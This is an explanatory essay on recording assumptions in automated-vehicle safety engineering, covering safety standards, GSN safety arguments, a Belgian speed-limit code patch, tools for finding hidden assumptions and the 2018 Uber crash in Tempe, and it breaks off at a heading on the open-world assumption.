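# Explicit Assumptions in Automated Vehicle Development and the Traceability of Safety Arguments

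## Automated driving, safety arguments and assumptions

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose driving system, while active, performs the entire driving task. Its developers must decide in advance how it will behave in traffic, which requires them to make assumptions, such as that a driver on a side road will give way, that lane markings are visible, or that a vaguely worded traffic rule has a particular meaning. An assumption here is a statement about the world, the law or the system that developers accept as true without proof and on which a requirement or a safety claim depends.

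An assumption is explicit when somebody has recorded it with its source, its reason and the conditions under which it holds, so that others can find and dispute it. An assumption that the system depends on but nobody has recorded is implicit, or hidden. Hidden assumptions often appear in program code as special cases. One proposed remedy is to move them into a knowledge representation, which is a store of facts and rules, separate from the programs that use it, that people can read and software tools can query.

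### From assisting a driver to replacing one

The car industry uses the six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver watches the road and steps in when something goes wrong. At Level 3 the system also watches the road and responds to what happens there, while a human stays ready to take over. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures but works only under particular conditions, a limit that Level 5 removes. The taxonomy uses the term "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task.

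Developers of a Level 2 assistance system must show that the system and an attentive driver work safely together, and the driver catches much of what the developers failed to foresee. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* that from Level 3 upwards, the system becomes responsible for manoeuvring through traffic, and its developers must assure safe behaviour between the vehicle and everyone around it. They must make design decisions, often years in advance, about situations that a driver used to judge on the spot.

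### Describing where and how a vehicle should drive

Public roads are an open context, meaning an environment that nobody can fully specify during design because it is too complex, too unpredictable or still changing. Engineers therefore design the system for a limited set of conditions, such as particular road types, weather and speeds, called the operational design domain (ODD). BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines the target operational domain as the real-world conditions the system may experience in deployment. The two can differ. For example, an ODD might exclude heavy snow even though it falls in the city where the vehicle operates.

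According to ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), no practical definition of an operational design domain (ODD) is exhaustive enough to cover everything that occurs in the target domain, so developers need an objective boundary between the two and fallback manoeuvres for when the vehicle crosses it. Simon Burton, then at the supplier Bosch, noted in the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020) that every restriction added to narrow the ODD can bring new sources of failure, such as the need to measure light levels continuously or more frequent handovers to a human driver. Narrowing the ODD also relies on the assumption that the vehicle can tell when it has crossed the boundary.

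Within these conditions, developers describe traffic as scenarios. A scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather, the road users and the relations among them, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time with the actions and events that connect them. For example, in one scene a car is forty metres from a pedestrian crossing and a woman stands at the kerb; in the next, she has stepped onto the road. The ODD lists crossings, pedestrians and daylight among the conditions the system can handle, but it does not describe what she does.

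Salem and colleagues define a behaviour specification as a consistent set of requirements that determine which manoeuvres a vehicle may perform under specified conditions. A manoeuvre here is an abstraction, such as "stop" or "follow the lane", that leaves the exact path open. A specification may permit several manoeuvres in the same scene.

### Why assumptions are unavoidable

A specification is finite, but the world it describes is, for practical purposes, infinite. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) uses the term "deductive gap" for what is lost when engineers derive a finite representation from an endlessly complex reality. Development involves many such steps, from intention to words, from words to requirements, and from requirements to models, and each can open a gap. One type is the specification gap, the difference between the effect a written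 specification has and the effect its writers intended. They cannot close this gap by comparing two documents, because they never wrote down everything they intended.

Developers also have to make assumptions about how other people will behave. Salem and colleagues consider a pedestrian who crosses just outside a marked crossing. It can be reasonable to assume that an adult would wait for the car to pass, but a child might walk out, believing they have right of way. The car has to do something in either case, so whatever behaviour its developers specify includes an assumption about the pedestrian.

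People also disagree about what counts as good driving. Passengers may want the car to stop only when a collision is imminent, whereas pedestrians may want it to slow early enough to show that it will respect their right of way. A developer who chooses a deceleration is deciding how to balance these preferences.

More testing reduces the uncertainty but does not eliminate it. Test results apply to the road only if the tested scenarios resemble the ones that matter there, which is itself an assumption. Burton proposes starting with a restricted set of scenarios and widening it as confidence grows, with continuous validation along the way. He acknowledges that understanding of the environment will never be complete, and that some influences on the vehicle will be "unknown unknowns". Developers cannot list these in a register of assumptions in advance because they are unaware of them.

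### Faults, insufficiencies and errors of AI components

*Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (2026) summarises a model in which violated assumptions cause differences between the behaviour a situation requires, the behaviour developers specified and the behaviour they implemented. The distinction between these three behaviours helps to explain why road-vehicle safety has more than one standard.

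ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. For example, a memory chip might fail or a programming error might corrupt a braking command, so that the vehicle no longer behaves as its designers intended. Engineers who apply the standard assume that the intended function is safe and look for ways the system might deviate from it. ISO is revising the series, and its draft of the part on supporting processes, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), reached the ballot stage on 14 October 2026.

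That premise is doubtful for automated driving, and ISO 21448 was written to examine it. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), or SOTIF, covers hazards that arise even when every component works as specified, and excludes the faults covered by ISO 26262. These hazards come from either performance insufficiencies, which are technical limits such as a sensor with too short a range, or specification insufficiencies, which are gaps or errors in what developers specified the system to do. ISO (2022) gives the example of an uncommon road sign that is missing from the specification, so the system cannot process it properly.

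An insufficiency can have no effect for years, until a specific condition of a scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it and starts a reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Suppose developers assume that pedestrians cross only on the marked area of a crossing, and specify that the car yields to them there. The specification is insufficient from the start, but nothing happens until a child steps out a few metres short of the markings. Harm follows if the car is too close and nobody regains control in time, and at Level 4 there may be no driver to do so. The standard's definition of a specification also includes requirements that developers derive from assumptions about other systems, so a mistaken assumption about somebody else's component can be a specification insufficiency too.

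Artificial intelligence (AI) components can have both kinds of problem. A neural network that recognises pedestrians can produce wrong outputs because its hardware fails or, even when the hardware works, because its training images contained too few people in wheelchairs. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, therefore adapts ISO 26262 to AI components that malfunction and ISO 21448 to those that are insufficient for their task. It concentrates on how to build a safety argument for the particular project, because applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast for a detailed list of properties that every safe AI component must have.

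### How a safety argument works

Automotive standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable in a given context by society's moral standards. No measurement alone can show that a vehicle meets this definition, so the manufacturer has to argue from test reports, analyses and design records that the remaining risk is acceptable. This reasoning is the safety argument. Together with the evidence and context it refers to, it forms the safety case.

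Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) argue in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that manufacturers could once simply collect the documents that standards require, but that this is no longer enough for automated driving, where international type-approval rules also require a safety argument. The documents do not explain how, together, they show that a vehicle is safe. According to *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), from the Technical University of Braunschweig, such an explanation would have to address the product, the process that produced it, compliance with standards and laws, the context of the argument, and whether the argument itself is sound.

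Many engineers draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines six core elements. A simplified argument about a pedestrian crossing can use all six.

| Element | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
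| Goal G1 | A claim, here the top one | The vehicle poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians when it approaches a marked crossing |
| Context C1 | Sets the scope of the claim | Urban roads in daylight, up to 50 km/h |
| Strategy S1 | Explains how lower claims support the higher one | Argue over detection and over stopping |
| Justification J1 | Gives a reason for the approach | A safe stop requires both capabilities |
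| Assumption A1 | A statement left unsupported on purpose | Pedestrians enter the road only within the marked area |
| Goal G2 | A supporting claim | The vehicle detects pedestrians in the marked area early enough to stop |
| Goal G3 | A supporting claim | The vehicle stops for every pedestrian it detects there |
| Solution Sn1 | Points to evidence for G2 | Report on detection tests |
| Solution Sn2 | Points to evidence for G3 | Report on braking tests |

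Arrows with solid heads lead from G1 through the strategy to G2 and G3, and from there to their test reports. Arrows with hollow heads link the context to G1, and the justification and assumption to the strategy. An assumption attached to a strategy applies to the entire argument below that strategy, whereas a justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

Suppose the child instead steps out five metres before the markings. Both test reports remain accurate, so an auditor who rechecks them will find nothing wrong. G2 and G3 also remain true, since they concern only the marked area. But the argument was that G1 holds if G2, G3 and A1 all hold, and A1 is false, so the reports no longer support G1. G1 may or may not be true, depending on how often people cross outside the markings and what the car does when they do, and the argument covers neither.

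In GSN, a reviewer can challenge A1 by drawing a dashed arrow to it from counter-evidence, such as a set of accident records, and can mark A1 with a cross as defeated if the challenge succeeds. SCSC warn that reviewers can easily challenge valid evidence when the fault lies in the inference drawn from it. They also caution that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. If the developers had left A1 out of the diagram, the argument would still have depended on it just as much, but the reviewer would have had no element to challenge.

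The same failure can occur between organisations. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a consortium of manufacturers, suppliers and academics, divides the safety of personal road transport into claims about the vehicle, its occupants and the road infrastructure. Even if all three are met, the overall claim can fail if one party made an invalid assumption about another's work. For example, a vehicle developer may assume that lane markings are freshly painted, while the road authority repaints them only when human drivers start to struggle. According to MISRA, no single organisation is responsible for catching such mismatches, and nobody knows how much the parties check these assumptions in practice. The consortium thinks formal contracts between the parties are probably impractical and suggests that each party at least document its significant assumptions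 about the others.

### The thesis in four claims

Salem and colleagues make a stronger case for writing assumptions down. They record specified behaviour in ontologies, formal vocabularies over which software can draw inferences, and conclude that explicit assumptions help developers both to identify specification insufficiencies and to treat them. Their evidence is two example scenarios under German law, which they worked through and evaluated themselves. That is enough to show that the method can work and too little to show how well it works in a full development project. The general thesis also bundles together several claims that could hold or fail separately:

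1. Explicit assumptions are easier to find. An engineer who wants to know what the system takes for granted about pedestrians can search a record, where otherwise she would have to reconstruct the answer from code, test settings and colleagues' memories. The advantage extends only to assumptions that somebody noticed and wrote down.

2. They are easier to challenge. A statement with a source and a reason gives a lawyer or a traffic researcher something definite to disagree with, even if they cannot read the program. This matters only if such people look at the record and have the standing to object.

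3. They are easier to update. If the record states the conditions under which an assumption holds, a change in the law or in traffic can prompt a review of the entries it affects. Someone has to keep the record in step with the vehicle's software, however, or it will describe a system that no longer exists.

4. They are easier to link to safety claims. This is traceability, the ability to follow recorded links from a source through requirements, design and tests to a safety claim, and back. With such links, developers who learn that A1 is false can look up which requirements, tests and claims relied on it. Without them, they may correct the behaviour at one crossing and leave the same assumption at work elsewhere in the vehicle.

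## How assumptions become hidden in software

Assumptions can enter a program through ordinary repairs. When a vehicle does something wrong on the road, an engineer may fix the problem by adding a special case to the code. If nobody records why the special case is right, it is called a processing exception. The term does not refer to run-time errors, which programmers also call exceptions, or to legal exceptions such as an ambulance's right to pass a red light.

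### A patch for speed-limit signs

Suppose a company tests a car in Flanders, the northern part of Belgium. On a rural road the car reads a 50 km/h sign, drives straight through a junction and stays at 50, although the general limit of 70 km/h applies again after the junction. An engineer adds the first two lines below to a program that already contains the rest.

```
on leaving_junction():
    last_speed_sign = none          # fix for ticket 4127

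function speed_limit():
    if last_speed_sign exists:
        return last_speed_sign.value
    return general_limit(road_type)
```

The assumption then drops out of sight in five steps:

1. A problem appears in the field. The car is too slow after a junction.
2. The engineer adds a special case. She knows that the car is in Belgium, but nothing in her two lines mentions it.
3. The test passes. The team replays the recorded drive and the car now speeds up after the junction. Because the recording comes from a Belgian road, the test cannot distinguish a Belgian rule from a universal one.
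4. The team loses the reason. The engineer changes jobs, the company replaces its ticket system, and the comment points to a ticket that nobody can open.
5. Later code comes to depend on the patch. A colleague writes a monitor that compares the car's speed limit with the digital map after every junction and marks the map as outdated if they differ. In a country where limits continue past junctions, the monitor will reject correct map data, which was the team's best chance of noticing the mistake.

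Programmers have long known about the fourth and fifth steps. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Identification and Extraction of Assumptions on GitHub*, quote the computer scientist Fernando Corbató, who said that design bugs often arise as a system evolves, "with early assumptions being forgotten as new features or uses are added".

Under Belgian law the patch is roughly right. A limit on a C43 sign (the usual round sign with a red edge) applies until the next junction or an end sign, according to the royal decree of 1 December 1975, as cited in an explanatory note printed by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives in its 2008–2009 session. MOW Vlaanderen, the Flemish mobility department, states the general rule more exactly, saying that the limit applies up to and including the next junction. Its list of signs that road authorities should remove includes end signs placed at a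 junction or just before one.

The patch is wrong in Austria, where the Supreme Court (OGH, 1967) held that only the end sign defined in the road traffic act can mark the end of a speed limit. A junction therefore does not end the limit, and the patched car would accelerate to the higher general limit while the lower one still applied. The act, as reproduced in a draft amendment from the Austrian Parliament, requires an end sign after every speed-limit sign, though the draft would let authorities omit it where a new limit begins. Haufe's *Geltung des Gebotes*, a German legal commentary, describes a similar rule for Germany, where a limit set by sign 274 ends only with the cancelling sign 278.

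Even in Belgium, the two lines don't quite match the law. Vlaanderen's documentation of the Flemish government's speed-limit data gives zone signs a separate code, ZC43. A zone limit covers an area, so the car should keep applying it after the first junction inside the zone. An ordinary C43 limit also ends at the sign for the start or end of a built-up area, according to lecture slides by Neos (2026), but the patch ignores this.

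A long record of trouble-free driving in Belgium would not reveal the Austrian problem, and it might make the function look safer than it is. *Proven In Use* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) warns against relying on a component's good history when the new conditions differ from the old ones. It cites the failed first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a navigation system from Ariane 4. The developers had left in a function that only Ariane 4 needed, to avoid requalifying the component. The paper adds that even a thorough review before reuse can miss assumptions that the designers never realised they were making.

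### The same assumption as an explicit record

The engineer could have written down what she knew. A record of the assumption might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | A limit set by a C43 sign applies up to and including the next junction, unless something else ends it earlier |
| Legal source | Belgian royal decree of 1 December 1975, Article 68.3 |
| Area of validity | Belgium; C43 signs but not ZC43 zone signs; until 31 May 2027 |
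| Reason | On a Flemish test route the car stayed at 50 km/h after a junction where the limit was 70 km/h again |
| Dependent requirements | R-31, choose a target speed after a junction; R-58, compare the speed limit with the map |
| Method of checking | Compare the car's limit after each junction with Flemish open data; have a lawyer review the entry when the law changes |

The end date reflects a real change in the law. According to codedelaroute.be's *Code de la voie publique* (2024), new Belgian road codes will replace the current one on 1 June 2027. The current code has been in force since 1976 and has been amended more than 120 times. The Vias institute, a Belgian road-safety organisation, reports that a royal decree of 30 June 2026 postponed the change to that date, and that many signs will change slightly. The junction rule may well stay in force under a different article number,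 so the end date in the record gives somebody a reason to check the reference.

The checking method is also realistic, within limits. Vlaanderen explains that an algorithm derives the speed limits on Flemish roads from the previous day's register of signs and roads, and that the government publishes the results as open data. Comparing the car's speed limits with this data would reveal a coding mistake in the car, but not a misreading of the law shared by the car's developers and the government's programmers. The data also doesn't cover Wallonia or Brussels.

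An assessor, who examines the safety argument independently, can answer some questions only from the code and others only from the record:

| Question | From the patch | From the record |
|---|---|---|
| What does the car do after a junction? | Yes, by reading or running the code | No, only what it should do |
| Why does it do that? | Only if ticket 4127 still exists | Yes |
| Which law supports it? | No | Yes |
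| Where, and until when, is it right? | No | Yes |
| What relies on it? | Partly, by finding the functions that use the variable | Yes, if the developers kept the list complete |
| How would anyone notice that it is wrong? | No | Yes |

She needs both and needs to know that they belong together. The program could connect them by querying the record with the country, date and type of sign before it discards anything, and keeping the sign if no record applies. In Austria the car would then stay at the lower limit, even if nobody on the team had read Austrian law.

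### Whether code is already explicit

Code is explicit in the sense that anyone with access can read and run it, and it cannot go out of date with respect to the software because it is the software. This is an advantage over a document, and the table reflects it. But the patch does not include the source of its assumption, the reason for it or the range in which it is valid, and even a careful reader cannot recover these from the code.

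Harel, Aßmann and colleagues (2023) explain in *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems* that when a program checks a condition in some places and not in others, a reviewer cannot tell whether the programmer thought the condition was always true, always false or irrelevant elsewhere, or forgot it. The speed-limit patch does not check the country, and its two lines would be identical whether the engineer believed that the rule was the same everywhere, the company sold cars only in Belgium, or she never thought about it.

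Constants can hide assumptions too. A reader who sees a braking limit of 7 m/s² can question the number, but it takes more effort to notice the assumption that the same number suits every situation in which the program uses it. An assumption can also be spread across a program so that no single line states it. Harel and colleagues give the example of a vehicle intended only for certain countries. Its developers never wrote down this restriction, but they programmed the vehicle throughout for driving on the right.

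A code comment with all six entries from the table above would be an explicit assumption, but comments in real projects often fall well short of that. Programmers do write assumptions down. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found 3,084 assumptions in the code comments of nine deep-learning frameworks. In one note they found in TensorFlow, a widely used framework, the writer says that there seems to be an assumption that a "weight" has only one user and that the team should add a check. A reader still doesn't learn who made the assumption, why, or what goes wrong when a weight has two users.

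### Finding assumptions that nobody recorded

An existing program may contain thousands of assumptions, and a team that wants to record them has to find them first. Harel and colleagues use "hidden" a little more broadly, to include assumptions that somebody did write down but that some of the people affected don't know about. They sort hidden assumptions by several perspectives, including these:

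| Perspective | Example |
|---|---|
| Application domain | A specification mentions lanes but not their widths, which implies that the same behaviour suits every width |
| Who is unaware | A limitation is written in the code, which customers cannot read |
| Structure of the specification | A traffic simulation separates road users from stationary obstacles, but a house on a truck is both |
| Specification language | Two rules respond to the same event, and their order depends on a convention of the language that readers may not know |
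| Program code | A constant applies equally wherever the program uses it |

They focus mainly on blind spots, meaning things that nobody considered despite good engineering practice. They also mention considerations that people raised but wrongly dismissed as inapplicable, without documenting the decision. The two problems need different remedies. If a colleague asked about Austria and the engineer answered "we don't sell there", one sentence in the record would have preserved that answer until the company started selling there. If nobody knew that Austrian law was different, the team had nothing to record and needed outside knowledge. An investigator who finds the patch years later cannot tell which of these happened.

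Harel and colleagues propose three ways of searching for hidden assumptions. An analyst can compare everything the project has produced, from requirements to sales brochures and user manuals, with general knowledge of the field and look for gaps in either. A tool can also generate questions from the structure of a specification, such as whether something could belong to both of any two categories, which leads to examples like the house on the truck. Finally, the team can search its own explanations, such as those in trouble tickets closed because "everything worked as expected", since they often contain knowledge about the system that its users and testers never received.

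A large system has too many pairs to ask about each one, so Harel and colleagues suggest sampling and heuristics. They also point out that unstated assumptions can keep a design simple and cheap, and that discussing every assumption takes time.

Small experiments with GPT-4 tested whether software could help identify assumptions. When asked what the standard formulas for a pendulum assume, GPT-4 listed thirteen assumptions, including a small angle and no friction, but left out that the pivot stays still and that the pendulum swings in a single plane. It answered correctly when asked about those two points directly, so it could supply the information but had not done so unprompted. The proposed remedy is to add general questions to the procedure, such as which points are fixed in space. For traffic software, an obvious one would be "in which countries is this true?"

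Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, have since built and measured a tool for written requirements. They define the hidden assumptions of a requirement R as

A(R) = W(R) \ E(R)

where W(R) is everything a competent software architect would have to assume or satisfy to implement the requirement correctly, and E(R) is the part that the requirement states. The tool first picks out underspecified words, such as "quickly". A large language model then works out what each word takes for granted and what could go wrong, a classifier assigns the assumption to one of six categories, and the language model suggests clarifications. A human analyst chooses or edits one, and the tool rewrites the requirement.

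Singh and colleagues tested the tool on a held-out part of their own collection of 312 requirements with 847 annotated assumptions. Precision is the share of reported assumptions that match an annotated one, recall is the share of annotated assumptions that the tool finds, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of vague keywords | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
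| Adapted version of QuARS, an older language analyser | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Language model with a plain instruction | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| HiddenLens | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

This is a clear improvement, but the recall of 0.78 is measured only against the assumptions that the annotators, who had help from a language model, thought of. The scoring also counts a match when the wording overlaps sufficiently, which is only a rough test of meaning. Singh and colleagues say that no linguistic signal marks a missing assumption, yet their tool starts from words that look underspecified. It may therefore miss assumptions in requirements that sound precise, such as "The car shall discard the last speed-limit sign on leaving a junction." They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to embedded systems, which include vehicle software, without separate validation.

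The human step also seems necessary, because in the hospital example the automatic rewriting inserted a phrase about archiving patient data into the middle of the system's name.

Yang and colleagues' tool, Assumption Miner, searches software projects on GitHub for words such as "assume" and uses a trained classifier to find other sentences that might contain an assumption. It can collect assumptions that people have already written down, but Yang and colleagues leave implicit ones to future work.

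Engineers can also look for hidden assumptions outside their own project. In *Toward Methods and Tools for Critical Examination of Disparate Systems*, Marron and Harel (2026) ask engineers and language models to criticise other people's machines shown in videos, then check which criticisms apply to the engineers' own systems. For a video of drones delivering packages, the models' questions included how the software could know that the ground was dry, and how anyone could confirm a delivery if the package might roll downhill. ChatGPT 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 typically produced 10 to 20 points per video, all of which Marron and Harel judged relevant. Human viewers noticed some things absent from the models' lists, and the lists included some things the viewers missed. I expect this method to be better for finding blind spots than searching the project's own documents, since the prompt comes from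 outside, but Marron and Harel have not yet measured its effect on a real development project.

### Testing instead of documenting

Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology set out to develop a framework for managing assumptions, working with the Volvo department responsible for electric propulsion. They ran the project within FFI, a research programme that the Swedish state and vehicle industry fund together. *ASSUME* (Eliasson, 2017), the project's final report, concludes that such frameworks are "not the answer" and describes them as unusable for the distributed development of complex products.

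He gives two main reasons. The first is that people make many assumptions without knowing it, so they never record them in the framework. The second is that the frameworks need structure and categories, but the assumptions in a modern car vary too much for a formal language to capture. The project tested one framework and got negative results, as the team had expected.

Eliasson instead proposes testing early, automatically and continuously, which he calls the only way to find faulty assumptions. Hardware is often unavailable while programmers write the software that controls it, so the team ran new code against computer models of the missing parts. Fewer faulty assumptions went undetected than with conventional analysis. Those that did were mainly in models of technology that other companies had developed, and Eliasson says that virtual tests can never replace real ones.

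These findings are strong evidence that engineers cannot simply sit down and list the assumptions behind a complex product. They are weaker evidence against frameworks in general, since the team tried only one, and weaker still for automated driving, which the project did not study. They also do not show whether recording an assumption is useful once someone has found it. If a test fails because a supplier's motor responds more slowly than expected, other teams may need to know, and they cannot determine from the test result alone which requirements relied on the expected response time.

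Testing also works better for some assumptions than for others. A real motor will respond slowly whatever the engineers believe, so a test can show that they are wrong. When a test checks an assumption about the law, someone has to supply the expected result and needs a source for it. If the test's author also believed that junctions end speed limits, the patched car could drive through a thousand simulated Austrian junctions without a failure.

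Eliasson's own recommendations allow for explicit knowledge. He also calls for advanced databases of the car's architecture, from which developers would generate the product together with the code. He rejects manual descriptions that people maintain alongside the real work.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo with an experimental automated driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

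The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and assigned it a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. It predicted an object's path from its goal and its previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever the classification changed.

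| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
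| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked her for more than four seconds before the software placed her even partly in the car's path. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", people who cross outside a crosswalk. The software assigned them no goal, although it could predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

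The software had no goal for jaywalkers, but adding one would probably not have helped the woman crossing the road by itself, because it would have applied only to objects that the software classified as pedestrians. The software also discarded an object's previous positions when it changed the classification, which seems at least as important as the missing goal. Discarding them makes sense only if a new classification means a new object, and here it was the same woman walking steadily across the road.

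Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions, among other revisions. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran the crash data through the new version. The new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because Uber changed several things at once, the simulation doesn't show how much each change contributed.

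In emergencies, when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³, the software also held back the brakes for one second. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. During that second, the system would recheck the hazard or the operator would take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision after the delay, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

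The delay began 1.2 seconds before the crash, at about 43 mph. The recorded speeds put the car roughly 22 metres away, so stopping in time would have taken a deceleration of a little over 8 m/s². That was beyond the software's limit but, ignoring the time the brakes need to build up force, below the roughly 9 m/s² that police calculated the car could average on that road. The special case therefore had a reason, which depended on the assumption that the operator would be watching the road.

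She was not. The NTSB named as the probable cause her failure to monitor the road and the system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture
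- the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

Investigators also criticised the loss of Volvo's own emergency braking as a backup. It switched off whenever Uber's system was active, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

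Uber's staff knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. The company trained its operators to expect them, operators reported that they occasionally encountered them, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Comparing the training material with the list of goals in the software, as Harel and colleagues would recommend, could have exposed the mismatch without any new data. A written record would have made that comparison easier, but Uber would still have needed someone responsible for making it, with the authority to keep the cars off the road until the company had addressed any mismatch.

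## Representing roads, traffic and operating conditions explicitly

Developers can compare two parts of a project, such as Uber's operator training and the goals in its software, only if the same words mean the same thing in both. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) discusses a safety case that relies on a network's low rate of missed pedestrians. That rate depends on what the labellers of the test images counted as a pedestrian. If they left out children on scooters but the behaviour specification includes them, the rate does not support the safety claim.

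An explicit model of the driving environment gives each term one recorded meaning. Developers enter definitions, general rules and facts about particular roads or recorded drives. Software can then derive further facts, report contradictions and answer questions, such as which recordings contain a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car.

### The six-layer model

*6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the environment into six layers. It compares the model to a board game in which layers 1 to 3 form the board, layer 4 contains the pieces, and layers 5 and 6 lie above the board and influence what happens on it.

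| Layer | Contents | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network and traffic guidance objects | A C43 sign showing 50 km/h |
| 2 | Roadside structures | A hedge beside a junction |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Lane markings at roadworks |
| 4 | Dynamic objects | A parked van |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | A wet road surface |
| 6 | Digital information | The current colour of a traffic light |

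The model grew from four layers to six, and some of its contents changed layers. In an earlier six-layer version for motorways, layer 1 held only the road, and layer 2 held the traffic infrastructure, including signs and markings. Scholtes and colleagues moved signs and markings to layer 1 so that layer 2 could hold the buildings, trees and street lamps along city roads. The label "layer 2" is therefore ambiguous unless the record also names the version.

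Even within one version, assigning objects to layers takes some judgement. A tree belongs to layer 2 while it stands, layer 4 while it falls, and layer 3 once it lies on the road. An earlier version defined "temporary" as lasting up to one day, which is too short for most roadworks, and Scholtes and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

The model covers only what is physically observable and leaves out goals, values, norms and expected behaviour. Layer 1 can contain a C43 sign with its position and number, but the law determines how far the speed limit extends. Scholtes and colleagues assume that German traffic law and the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals give signs, lights and markings their meaning. A team in Flanders would have to replace that assumption with one based on Belgian law and record the rule about junctions separately.

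### A lane and a sign in OWL

Developers can write such a model in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium that is based on formal logic. In OWL, a class is a kind of thing, an individual is one particular thing, and a relation connects individuals. The Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL) adds if-then rules. This example, in simplified notation, describes the Belgian speed limit:

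```
Classes
    SpeedLimitSign, Lane
    every C43Sign is a SpeedLimitSign
    nothing is both a SpeedLimitSign and a Lane

Facts about individuals
    C43Sign(sign_7)
    Lane(lane_1)   Lane(lane_2)   Lane(lane_3)
    has_value(sign_7, 50)
    applies_to(sign_7, lane_1)
    continues_as(lane_1, lane_2)

Rule
    C43Sign(?s) ^ applies_to(?s, ?a) ^ continues_as(?a, ?b)
        -> applies_to(?s, ?b)
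```

The three individuals of the class Lane are successive stretches of the same lane, with a junction between lane_2 and lane_3. The relation continues_as connects two stretches only if no junction separates them. In the rule, ?s, ?a and ?b are variables and ^ means "and". If a C43 sign applies to one stretch and that stretch continues as another, the sign also applies to the other.

A program called a reasoner combines the definitions, facts and rule, and here derives two facts that nobody entered: sign_7 is a speed-limit sign, because every C43 sign is one, and the sign applies to lane_2.

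### What a reasoner can establish

A reasoner can also find contradictions. If somebody enters sign_7 as a lane by mistake, the reasoner reports an inconsistency, because nothing can be both a sign and a lane. If the developers have specified that a sign shows only one value, the reasoner also reports an inconsistency when the data contains both 50 and 70 for the same sign. It cannot determine which value is right, and it detects no problem if the data contains only the wrong one.

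Westhofen and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that perceives a pedestrian moving at 40 km/h, which would contradict an ontology that sets a lower maximum speed for pedestrians. The reasoner can report the conflict, but an engineer has to find out whether the sensor reading was wrong, the software mistook a cyclist for a pedestrian, or the assumed maximum is too low.

A reasoner cannot discover a sign that nobody entered, but it can check whether a list of scenario types covers everything that the ontology defines as a scenario. Checking whether the ontology covers the traffic in a real city requires empirical evidence. Westhofen and colleagues propose to study recorded traffic conflicts and add a new factor to the ontology whenever the existing ones cannot explain a conflict. They expect unexplained conflicts to become rarer over time. This relies on their explicit assumptions that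 the number of safety-relevant factors is finite and that each factor leaves recognisable traces in the data.

### The open-world assumption

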